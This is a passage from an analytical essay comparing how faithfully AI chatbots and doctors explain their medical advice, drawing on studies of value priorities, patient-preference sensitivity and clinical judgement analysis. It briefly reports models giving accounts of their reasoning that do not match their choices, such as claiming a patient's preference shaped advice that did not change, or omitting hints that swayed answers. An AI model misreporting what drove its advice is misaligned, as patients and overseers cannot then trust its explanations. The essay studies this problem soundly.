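Somewhat better evidence suggests that the later stages of training help. In the same experiment, Llama models trained to follow instructions scored higher than versions without that training (0.22 versus 0.08 for the larger model and 0.29 versus 0.02 for the smaller), though the intervals around these scores overlap too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a similar pattern in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The predictive gain generally rose through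 the later stages and reached 34.3% for the final version of the largest reasoning model.

Researchers have also begun to train models on tested causes of model behaviour. In a 2026 project, an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts until it found the cause. For example, a Gemma model kept misreading a simple piece of code whose inputs were called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error nearly disappeared.

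The researchers used thousands of these findings to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved, even at predicting the effect of planted hints, which the training had not included. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On the hint test, only the larger model improved noticeably, from 0.59 to 0.68. Self-explanations in the project helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate.

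The project found no sign that a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. A Llama model trained on a Qwen model's behaviour predicted the effects of edits as well as the Qwen model did after the same training. This suggests that a hospital might learn as much about what would change a chatbot's advice by training a second model on the chatbot's past answers as by asking the chatbot. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but the results don't conflict, because it studied models without this training.

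## Whether the stated ethical reasoning matches the values in the choices

A tester can check a clinical reason by deleting the finding behind it and asking the question again. Ethical reasons are harder to check this way. If the chatbot tells the woman with atrial fibrillation that preventing a stroke mattered more than avoiding a bleed, it is describing how it weighed two risks in her case, and that weighing is not a finding the tester can delete.

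There may also be no correct answer to check the model's weighing against. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive intensive care, perhaps with severe disabilities. Her parents want treatment to continue, several of her clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate, and the law permits either course. A model could recommend continuing treatment or switching to comfort care without making a medical error.

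A tester can compare the values that a model's replies present as important with the values that its choices favour across many such cases. *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,182 multiple-choice questions about medical ethics and 1,466 open questions about clinical dilemmas. Replies to the open questions earn points for each consideration that experts thought a good answer should cover. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7% on the open ones, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 65.5% and 40.1%. A model can evidently know the principles and still fail to bring them up. But a reply could also earn full marks without revealing how the model weighed the principles, so scoring the replies alone isn't enough.

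### Working out the weights from the choices

Chandak and colleagues built a test, VALUEPRISM, that infers value priorities from choices, partly because earlier studies had found that neither models nor doctors always act on the values they profess. The test has 50 invented cases, each with two options that a doctor could reasonably recommend. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited about half of the rest. Each option is tagged by whether it promotes, violates or is neutral towards autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

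One case is a psychiatric emergency in which the doctor can hold the patient in hospital involuntarily. According to the tags, the hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. The researchers count "promotes" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1. They then subtract the tags of the other option, which I will take to be discharge, from the tags of the hold. Each difference, Δ, goes into this formula:

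log-odds of choosing the hold = w(A)Δ(A) + w(B)Δ(B) + w(N)Δ(N) + w(J)Δ(J)

Each w is the weight a decision-maker gives to a principle, identified by its first letter. Log-odds of 0 mean the decision-maker is equally likely to choose either option, and positive log-odds mean the hold is more likely.

Suppose discharge has the opposite tags. The differences are then +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. The table applies the formula, with invented weights, to two imaginary doctors who differ only in how much they care about autonomy.

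| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Dr Brown | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 40% |

The researchers work backward from somebody's choices to the weights that best predict them. A single case isn't enough to determine the weights, because a doctor who chooses the hold may care a great deal about preventing harm or very little about autonomy. Adding cases where different combinations of principles conflict helps to tell these explanations apart.

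Finally, the researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = exp(w ÷ 0.262) ÷ the sum of exp(w ÷ 0.262) for all four principles

The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Autonomy's share is 14% for Dr Adams and 78% for Dr Brown.

Autonomy has a 78% share for Dr Brown, but it doesn't settle 78% of her decisions, since she still chooses the hold two times in five. Converting weights to shares also makes a more decisive person look more one-sided. If all of Dr Adams's weights doubled, their proportions would stay the same, but the share for beneficence would rise from 45% to 62%.

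### What the models chose and what they wrote

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the cases to 12 models, ten times each, with instructions to advise the patient as an experienced physician. Twenty-five US physicians also answered every case once. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model, however, gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no more likely to change its answer on the cases that divided the physicians.

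No physician answered the same case twice, so this doesn't show that models are more consistent than doctors. The finding still matters because so many people can use one model. A patient who dislikes her doctor's priorities can ask a second doctor, who may well have different ones, but if she asks the same chatbot again, she will probably get the same recommendation.

The table gives the inferred shares for the physicians as a group and for six of the models.

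| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

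Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2 were outliers, meaning their overall priorities were further from the physician group's than those of about 95% of individual physicians. All four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, while the physicians gave it 44%.

Chandak and colleagues emphasise that the other eight models fell within the physicians' range. But in their data, all 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did as a group, and six gave it less than *any* of the 25 individual physicians, whose weights ranged from 17% to 81%. Although the individual figures are rough because each depends on only 50 answers, the models all differ from the group in the same direction.

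A patient could not easily have learned this from the replies. The researchers used another model to tag the principles each sentence discussed, then calculated a coverage score for each reply. The score is the share of the principles favouring each option that the reply mentioned, averaged over the two options. In the psychiatric case, a reply that mentions every principle except justice covers all of the principles for the hold and half of those against it, so it scores 0.75. Coverage averaged 0.86 and was high for all the models.

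A similar score, based on how much of the reply discussed each principle, had a lower average of 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may write more about the values behind the option they choose. That seems likely, but this score can't show it because the formula doesn't include which option the model chose.

A model can therefore repeatedly mention a patient's right to decide but give that right little weight in its recommendations. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since mentioning a value isn't the same as claiming that it decided the recommendation. The researchers didn't record which value each reply presented as decisive, so they couldn't show that a model's stated reasons contradicted its choices.

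Another of their experiments shows more directly how much a patient's wishes counted. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after rewording the phrases in each case that expressed values. The recommendation changed in fewer than 9% of runs, compared with 3% when they changed nothing. They then reversed the meaning of these phrases so that, for example, a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. This changed the recommendation in 23% of runs. The models were responding to more than the wording, but in roughly three runs out of four the reversal did not change the recommendation. In some of those cases, other considerations may have reasonably outweighed the reversed one, but the average doesn't show how often.

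### How much depends on the tags

All of these shares depend on the tags, and doctors often disagree about the tags. Eight doctors retagged the cases without seeing the original tags. On average, two of them agreed with each other 59% of the time, and they agreed with the original tags 70% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated that principle.

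When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the shares with the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The claim that GPT-5.2 has unusual priorities is therefore better supported than the claim that beneficence makes up two-thirds of them.

The anticoagulant decision shows why tagging is difficult. It can be tagged as a conflict between beneficence and nonmaleficence, in which case recommending the drug puts benefit ahead of safety. But in VALUEPRISM, an option violates nonmaleficence if it introduces harm *or fails to prevent foreseeable harm*. A stroke is a foreseeable harm, so a careful annotator could decide that withholding the drug violates nonmaleficence too. Under those tags, recommending the drug may put safety first.

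The formula also assumes that a decision-maker gives each principle the same weight in every case. A doctor might reasonably defer much more to a patient deciding on a hip operation than to one in a psychiatric crisis. VALUEPRISM would average the two into one moderate weight for autonomy that describes neither decision well.

### When patients state their own values

When a patient tells a chatbot what matters to her, it may reassure her that it has taken this into account. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether patients' stated values also change the recommendations of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

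Basu used 13 versions each of two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and the other about a patient with chest discomfort. In one version the patient expressed no preference, and in each of the others she made a statement such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." Each model answered every version once, for 104 trials in total, and rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5.

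Whenever the patient had stated a preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged it. This means little by itself, because Basu instructed them to take preferences into account and to enter true or false for whether they had done so. They also had to report whether the preference had *influenced* the recommendation, and those answers are more informative. Three models reported an influence every time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time.

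To measure the actual change, Basu calculated a sensitivity index:

index = |rating with the preference − rating without it| ÷ 4

The index is the change in points divided by 4, the largest possible change on a scale from 1 to 5. The average index ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but it is 13% to 27%. The lower figures appear to come from dividing by 4 twice.

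Even the corrected figures don't show that the models changed their recommendations too little. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever she thinks about side effects. Four of the 12 patient statements, such as a request to hear all the options, gave no reason to make treatment more or less aggressive, yet they count towards the average. Claude and Gemini also started with cautious recommendations, rated 2. A patient who wanted more caution could lower that rating by only one point, which limits the index to 0.25.

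The direction of the change is better evidence. Eight of the statements clearly called for either more aggressive or less aggressive treatment. DeepSeek's ratings moved in the direction called for on all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's on six each, and Gemini's on five. On the other three, Gemini's average rating stayed the same or moved the opposite way, although by Gemini's account the patient's preference had influenced its recommendation. This may be a real mismatch between the model's account and its advice. But the evidence is slight because there were only two cases and one run of each version, and the advice may have changed in ways that the rating did not measure.

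Basu also had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision before it recommended anything. In the one case tested, the model's index fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The drop is too small to show that the list did harm, but there is no sign that writing more about the patient's values made the advice follow them more closely.

### Labels for a model's values

Patients and hospitals could more easily account for a model's priorities if somebody measured and published them. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announces a paper in the journal *NEJM AI* that proposes a label for this purpose. Isaac Kohane, who led the paper, also worked on VALUEPRISM. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that a "Values In the Model" label would report how a tool behaves on a library of cases where the decision depends on values.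 It might show that a tool usually agrees with the choices of most insurers but not with those of most patients.

A label based on tests seems more useful than a model's own description of its values. When Basu had GPT-5.2 report its default priorities before giving advice, its ratings moved in the right direction for five of the eight statements instead of four. An improvement of one statement is too small to justify relying on such reports.

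Basu compares the labels to nutrition labels on food, but a model's priorities, unlike the sugar content of a biscuit, may change with the subject. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. One case of each kind can't establish a pattern, but the difference suggests that a label would need separate figures for different areas of medicine.

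Labels would also go out of date. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. Autonomy's share rose from 6% to 12%, and justice's fell from 14% to 6%. A hospital that had chosen GPT-5.2 for the model's priorities would have needed a new label within about six months.

The woman with atrial fibrillation might still find a label useful as a warning. If it showed that a chatbot often overrides what patients want, she would know to state her wishes clearly and check whether the advice took account of them. But she wouldn't learn from the label how many bleeds the chatbot treats as acceptable to prevent one stroke.

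### Who makes the decision

The choice of cases can also affect which values a model seems to have. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 invented dilemmas about rare diseases, each with two options representing different principles. Every model chose justice most often, in 57% to 70% of the dilemmas that offered it. The models mostly favoured equal distribution of resources over giving priority to the patients in greatest need.

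When autonomy and beneficence conflicted, all the models tended to choose autonomy. In VALUEPRISM, 11 of the 12 models gave beneficence more weight than autonomy. The studies used different models and methods, so both findings could be right. But a buyer who saw only one finding would get a very different impression of how much weight language models give to a patient's wishes, depending on which one it was.

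Zhao and colleagues found that the models' choices also varied with whether a committee, a medical team or an individual was making the decision. For OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 3.7 times as high with a medical team as with a committee, and 5.7 times as high with an individual. For example, if a model chose autonomy in 40% of the committee dilemmas, odds 5.7 times as high would mean choosing it in 79% of the dilemmas with an individual. The odds of choosing beneficence were 3.5 times as high with a medical team as with a committee, and 4.2 times as high with an individual.

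The paper calls this an authority bias and concludes that models favour autonomy when the patient decides and beneficence when clinicians do. Its evidence is weaker than that conclusion because it compared different dilemmas instead of changing the decider within the same dilemma. Committees tend to face different problems from individual doctors. For example, a committee may have to divide a budget among many patients, which is a good reason to think about fairness.

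It is also unclear how often the individual was a patient. The individual roles listed in the paper's methods are all clinicians, such as surgeons and geneticists. The figures for justice are even less reliable, because almost all responses to justice dilemmas involved committees.

Zhao and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so their results can't show whether models disclose that their recommendations depend on who is deciding. A tester could find out by describing a child who might receive an expensive gene therapy and changing only whether a hospital committee, her doctor or her parents will decide. If the recommendation changed but the explanation mentioned only the price of the drug, the model would have omitted a factor that affected its recommendation. If it explained that a committee must also consider other patients, readers could judge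 whether that was a good reason.

### Unpopular choices with a matching principle

A model's choices can differ from most people's and still match its stated values. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, on dilemmas about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, and Patient A had not. The models answered the same questions that people had answered in an earlier study.

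The models and the people both rated Patient B as highly responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of the people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. The models also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than the people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence, but accept that the models' position is consistent. A person can believe that a smoker is responsible for smoking and also that hospitals shouldn't punish smokers. People who disagree can at least see the principle and argue with it, which is much better than having a model that states one value and follows another.

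The researchers examined the written reasoning in 450 further trials with five models. In 279 of these, the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of those 279 trials, the model wrote that Patient B was responsible and then gave fairness as the reason for setting that aside.

This result comes closest of any in these studies to comparing a model's stated reason with its choice in the same case, but it has several weaknesses. Software classified the reasoning by searching for keywords, and it would be hard to defend a random draw without using some word for fairness. For the two GPT models, the researchers could see only an explanation written for the reader, because OpenAI doesn't release the original reasoning. They also didn't change anything to test whether the stated principle had produced the choice.

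The main experiment varied one relevant fact: whether Patient B could have known about the health risks. When Patient B had known, models gave the kidney to Patient A in 24.2% of trials and rated a decision based on behaviour 5.3 out of 7 for unfairness. When Patient B had no access to the information, models chose Patient A in 7.5% of trials and the unfairness rating was 6.2. The choices and the stated principle moved together, as they should if the principle matters. But if the models had set responsibility aside, what Patient B knew would not have affected their choices, so responsibility must still have counted in some trials.

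Some of the agreement between principle and choice may arise because the models could see their earlier answers. They normally answered questions about several patients in a row in the same conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. A model that has just called one decision unfair may be more likely to avoid a similar decision in the next case, which would make its values look more settled than they are.

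Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, behaved differently in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026). They generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to differences between the patients in the older study that people often consider relevant, such as age and general health. This is reasonable, but in some of the older cases the patients differed only in how much they drank. The models had to pick one of them, and usually picked the lighter drinker. It would be worth asking the newer models the same question without a random option, to see whether they keep to the principle when it is harder to follow.

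A stated principle is also a poor guide to a model's choices if it changes whenever somebody rephrases the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open-weight models several versions of the same moral scenario, all within one ethical theory such as utilitarianism. They translated the replies into formal logic and found contradiction rates ranging from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. None of the scenarios was medical. The versions also raised slightly different moral questions, so some of the variation may have been reasonable. Larger models gave stable recommendations in VALUEPRISM, but nobody has yet checked whether the principles they give for those recommendations are equally stable.

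### Comparing the decisive value with the choice

None of these studies compares the value a model calls decisive in each case with the value its choices reveal. A tester could do this by repeatedly asking for a recommendation and the main reason for it, and then changing one consideration at a time. The table shows invented results for two models in a version of the psychiatric case. Both recommend the hold and give the patient's risk of suicide as the decisive reason.

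| Version of the case | Model 1 recommends the hold | Model 2 recommends the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Reworded, with the same meaning | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Much lower risk of suicide | 8 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| A hospital committee decides instead of the doctor | 43 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

Model 1's choices support its explanation. Model 2's choices hardly respond to the risk of suicide and respond strongly to the committee, which its explanation never mentioned. The tester doesn't need to decide whether the hold is right or which principle a lower risk of suicide belongs to, so disagreements about value tags don't affect the result.

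Researchers could test a model's priorities across many cases by asking it to rank the four principles and comparing the ranking with weights inferred from its choices. They would still need tags, preferably from clinicians and ethicists who had no part in writing the cases. They should report how far the result changes when the annotators disagree, and include the models people now use, since the newest model in VALUEPRISM is from July 2026.

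The woman's question allows a stricter test because her values imply an answer. If the drug prevents three strokes for every two serious bleeds it causes, as in the earlier example, the advice should change when she considers a bleed one and a half times as bad as a stroke.

A tester could give the chatbot these figures and vary only how bad the patient considers a bleed. If the chatbot recommended the drug every time but said it had followed her view of bleeding, its stated reasoning would be false. The tester could establish this without deciding how bad a bleed is.

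## How well clinicians account for their own advice

The woman with atrial fibrillation could ask a doctor instead. If he says that her risk of stroke outweighed the risk from her falls, his explanation of his advice may be no more accurate than the chatbot's. How accurately doctors explain their own advice bears on Zohny's comparison of models with doctors. Psychologists have tested doctors' accounts of their decisions for decades, with a method that closely resembles some of the newer tests of language models.

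### Recovering a doctor's weights

The method is called *clinical judgement analysis*, and it usually has four steps:

1. Researchers invent a large number of patients who differ in a fixed list of details, called cues, such as age or blood pressure.
2. A doctor reads each case and makes a decision, or rates how likely she would be to treat.
3. The researchers use regression, a statistical technique, to find the weight on each cue that best reproduces her answers.
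4. They ask her how much each cue influenced her and compare her answers with the weights.

With 13 cues, the regression fits this formula separately for each doctor:

rating ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Each x is the value of one cue for one patient, and each w is the weight the doctor gave that cue. Researchers usually rescale the weights to run from −1 to +1, where 0 means the cue had no influence. Chandak and colleagues used a similar calculation to infer how the physicians in their study prioritized the four principles of medical ethics.

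A formula this simple can fit a doctor's answers well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish GPs and patients with chronic low back pain, the formulas accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in the GPs' ratings of severity and 71% in their ratings of future disability. But a good fit doesn't mean that the doctor added up weighted cues in her head. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for research using this method, says that the formula predicts a doctor's judgements and identifies the cues that affected them, without necessarily describing her thoughts.

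### What GPs said about prescribing cholesterol drugs

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England. Each GP read 130 imaginary cases on a computer, all described using the same 13 cues, and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards, the researchers asked each GP which way each cue had pushed their decisions and how much it had counted, from 0 to 10.

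The researchers got usable ratings from 33 doctors and interview answers from 34. The table compares the two for eight of the cues.

| Information about the patient | Doctors who said it made a difference (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings it significantly affected (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
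| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Signs of narrowed arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Personality | 14 | 2 |

Of the 13 cues, the average doctor said that about ten had made a difference, but only about four had a statistically significant effect. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a doctoral thesis on GPs' prescribing and their estimates of heart risk, also found that about four cues influenced the average doctor.

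Evans and colleagues' scatter plot clearly shows that doctors were usually right when they said a cue hadn't influenced their decisions, but a cue they said had influenced them might or might not have done so. The paper doesn't give a single score for how well the doctors' statements matched their decisions.

Some doctors probably gave family history a little weight even when its effect on their ratings was not statistically significant. Even with 130 cases, a weight below about 0.13 would usually fail the test for significance if the formula explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings. But doctors still seem to have exaggerated the influence of family history. The typical doctor rated its influence at 7 out of 10 and that of cholesterol at 9, while the average weights were 0.06 for family history and 0.38 for cholesterol.

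Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors were medically relevant but found it too complex to weigh so many at once. If so, a doctor's account may describe what she learned about heart disease better than how she made her decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described the method children learn at school to explain how it had added two numbers.

### Whether doctors recognise their own policies

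Perhaps doctors know how they decide but can't put numbers on it. To test this, researchers have shown doctors several sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British GPs chose from policies describing their own and other GPs' prescribing. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had calculated from their decisions.

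If a doctor can't reliably pick out a policy she stated herself, she may fail to recognise the calculated one only because such descriptions are hard to recognise.

In a second experiment in the same paper, researchers recorded which pieces of information 30 GPs chose to look at before deciding. The GPs' ratings of how much each piece had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had affected their decisions. The paper suggests that GPs know how much attention they paid to each piece of information, rather than how much it affected their decisions. A doctor who always checks the family history but hardly uses it might sincerely report that it mattered.

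In *Practitioners' Insight into Their Own Decisions about Prescribing Antibiotics in Respiratory Infections*, Wigton, Darr and colleagues (2004), researchers in the United States, applied the recognition test to antibiotic prescribing. They expected practitioners to pass because recent studies had suggested that people could recognise their own policies. They asked 81 primary care practitioners whether they would prescribe antibiotics in each of 20 cases, and sorted the resulting policies into nine groups. They then asked practitioners to pick out their own policy from nine bar charts, one showing that policy and eight typifying the other groups. Nine of the 54 who took this part chose correctly.

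Wigton and colleagues give the success rate as 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine charts. But 9 out of 54 is 17%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. In a group this small, a rate of 17% would be consistent with either guessing or modest self-knowledge. The charts may also have been inaccurate, since the researchers had to estimate eight weights from only 20 yes-or-no decisions.

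Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, explains that self-insight studies compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one by a statistician and one by the person, and that either can be wrong. Harries examined and rejected two explanations for the GPs' mismatches that didn't assume a lack of insight: that the doctors had insight but couldn't state it, and that the linear formula had created the pattern.

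### Evidence that people know more than this

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential 1977 paper that people are mostly unaware of what produces their choices and largely infer their explanations afterwards. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenged this view with much larger experiments. The participants were members of the US public, not doctors.

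Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine ways. They then reported how much each feature had counted. The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict this correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

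About half of the participants in the home studies had an easy task, because they had used only one feature and just had to name it. But the correlations for everyone else were almost as high, at 0.75 and 0.82.

To test whether people were just applying common sense, the researchers paid other participants to estimate the weights from someone else's choices. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the same logic to models, replacing one model's explanation with another's, and also found a small advantage for the model's own explanation.

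Morris and colleagues criticize older research on such choices for assuming that everyone weighs all the features. Only 40% of their own participants did. Many others used shortcuts, such as counting the features on which one home was better. A formula that ignores shortcuts can make an accurate report of how someone chose look wrong.

This is good evidence that people can know the reasons for some choices, but it may not carry over to medicine. Few people mind admitting that they chose a flat for its kitchen, but a doctor who admits ignoring a patient's family history is admitting to something close to a mistake, so she has a motive to remember using it. The participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Even then, their accuracy in reporting how much weight they gave each feature ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who felt insightful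 were no more accurate than the rest.

### Doctors' values

Some of the Plymouth doctors openly gave moral reasons for their decisions. In the interviews, 19 said they were less likely to treat smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some thought the drug would be wasted on a smoker, and others wanted to withhold it until the patient quit smoking. Doctors commonly saw little point in helping people who wouldn't help themselves. In the ratings, 11 doctors gave smoking a significant negative weight and 3 a positive one, so at least some of them followed the policy they described.

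They were less accurate about how much patients' wishes influenced them. Although 27 of the 34 said the patient's attitude to treatment had counted, it significantly affected the ratings of only 16. Surveys that rely on doctors' own accounts could therefore overstate how much patients' wishes count. In *Physicians' perceptions, reported experience, and perceived structural barriers to shared decision-making*, for example, 542 South Korean physicians reported giving almost equal importance to patients' views and their own when making decisions.

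Doctors also disagree about whether their own values affect their advice. *Associations between physicians' personal preferences for end of life decisions* (2024) reports a survey of 1,157 physicians in Europe, North America and Australia. When caring for dying patients, 62% said they considered what they would want for themselves, but only 29.7% believed that this affected their recommendations. Another survey found that physicians' personal values were linked to whether they set a stricter standard for patients' decision-making capacity when a treatment was riskier. About a quarter of respondents didn't recognize that their values affected these assessments. Neither survey included observations of doctors making real decisions, so neither can show how large the effect was.

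### What stands behind a doctor's account

Other people can examine a doctor's advice, so a patient doesn't usually have to rely on how well the doctor understands his own reasoning. The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading British case on what a doctor must tell a patient.

In 1999, Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this because she thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and that diabetic women would all ask for a caesarean if she told them about the risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He went short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

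The court found in Montgomery's favour and held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risks of the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The doctor should also explain why she considers one option medically preferable.

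Under that last requirement, the doctor must give her honest opinion, but she doesn't have to know what caused it. Lady Hale, one of the judges, suspected that McLellan's reluctance to offer caesareans was partly moral, writing that "whatever Dr McLellan may have had in mind", it didn't look like a purely medical judgement. The court didn't need to determine McLellan's reasons, because she should have disclosed the risk in either case.

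The case also shows how outsiders can catch a mismatch between a stated rule and a decision without knowing what the clinician was thinking. McLellan testified that she would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She had estimated 3.9 kilograms, but that was for a birth at 38 weeks, and she had already arranged to induce labour at 38 weeks and five days. She accepted in court that an estimate for the planned date would have been above 4 kilograms.

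In a later case, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist hadn't discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she didn't think they were appropriate for him. The UK Supreme Court had to decide who determines which alternative treatments are reasonable. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*, the test is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) adds that a doctor who prefers one treatment still can't tell the patient only about that one.

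This is a test of justification. A cardiologist passes it if responsible colleagues would defend her judgement, even if she reached it out of habit. Motive matters more when a patient alleges discrimination or when the doctor has taken money from a drug company. Even then, investigators would learn more from the payments and how she treated other patients than from her explanation.

A chatbot or the company that provides it could supply some of the things that support a doctor's account:

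- *Recognised sources.* Doctors learn from a curriculum that their profession has approved. A provider can restrict retrieval to good guidelines, but the model also draws on training text that no profession has approved.
- *A record made at the time.* A provider could do better than a doctor here. It can store the patient's exact words, the passages the model retrieved, the version of the model and the full reply, whereas a doctor's notes are a summary. The record helps only if the patient or an investigator can get hold of it.
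- *Questions to the patient.* A doctor can ask the woman whether she hit her head when she fell, and then examine her. A chatbot can ask too, as AMIE does, but it can't examine her or notice that she is unsteady on her feet.
- *Disclosure of risks and alternatives.* A model can list these clearly and at any length. To know which risks are material to this patient, it has to find out what matters to her and then use what it learns, and the evidence that models do so is mixed.
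- *Answerability.* Colleagues can challenge a doctor, courts can question her about what she did, and a licensing body can end her career. A company can pay damages or withdraw a product. The model itself has no licence to lose, and if someone asks it months later why it gave the advice, it will write a new explanation.

The woman's doctor can supply much of what the chatbot lacks if he reads its advice and takes responsibility for his own. If she acts on the chatbot's advice at home, the company may be the only one answerable for it.

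### Comparing doctors with models

Studies have found that both doctors and models often cite facts that had little measurable effect on their decisions. The model study most similar to judgement analysis is *Walk the Talk?*, in which Matton and colleagues also calculated how much each fact affected a model's answers and compared this with its explanations.

These results don't show whether doctors or models explain their advice better, because the tests asked for different things. The Plymouth doctors described their general policy after 130 cases, while the models explained one answer at a time. The researchers also asked the doctors about every cue on a list, so the doctors couldn't leave one out. The models could, and some omitted hints that had changed most of their answers. Evans and colleagues gave the doctors no misleading hints, so their finding that doctors are usually right about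 what they ignored doesn't cover influences that weren't on the list, such as tiredness or the previous patient.

Judgement analysis also avoids a problem that weakens the medical tests of models. In those tests, deleting one fact can leave others that point to the same answer. Evans and colleagues instead varied all 13 cues almost independently. If a doctor followed the earlier rule that requires three of five signs, regression across many mixed cases would give all five a positive weight and confirm her claim to use them all. However, random combinations can produce unusual patients, and invented cases leave things out. *Factors influencing UK arthroplasty surgeons' decision-making*, an experiment with knee surgeons, points out that such cases measure how people tend to respond and can't predict exactly what they would do with a real patient.

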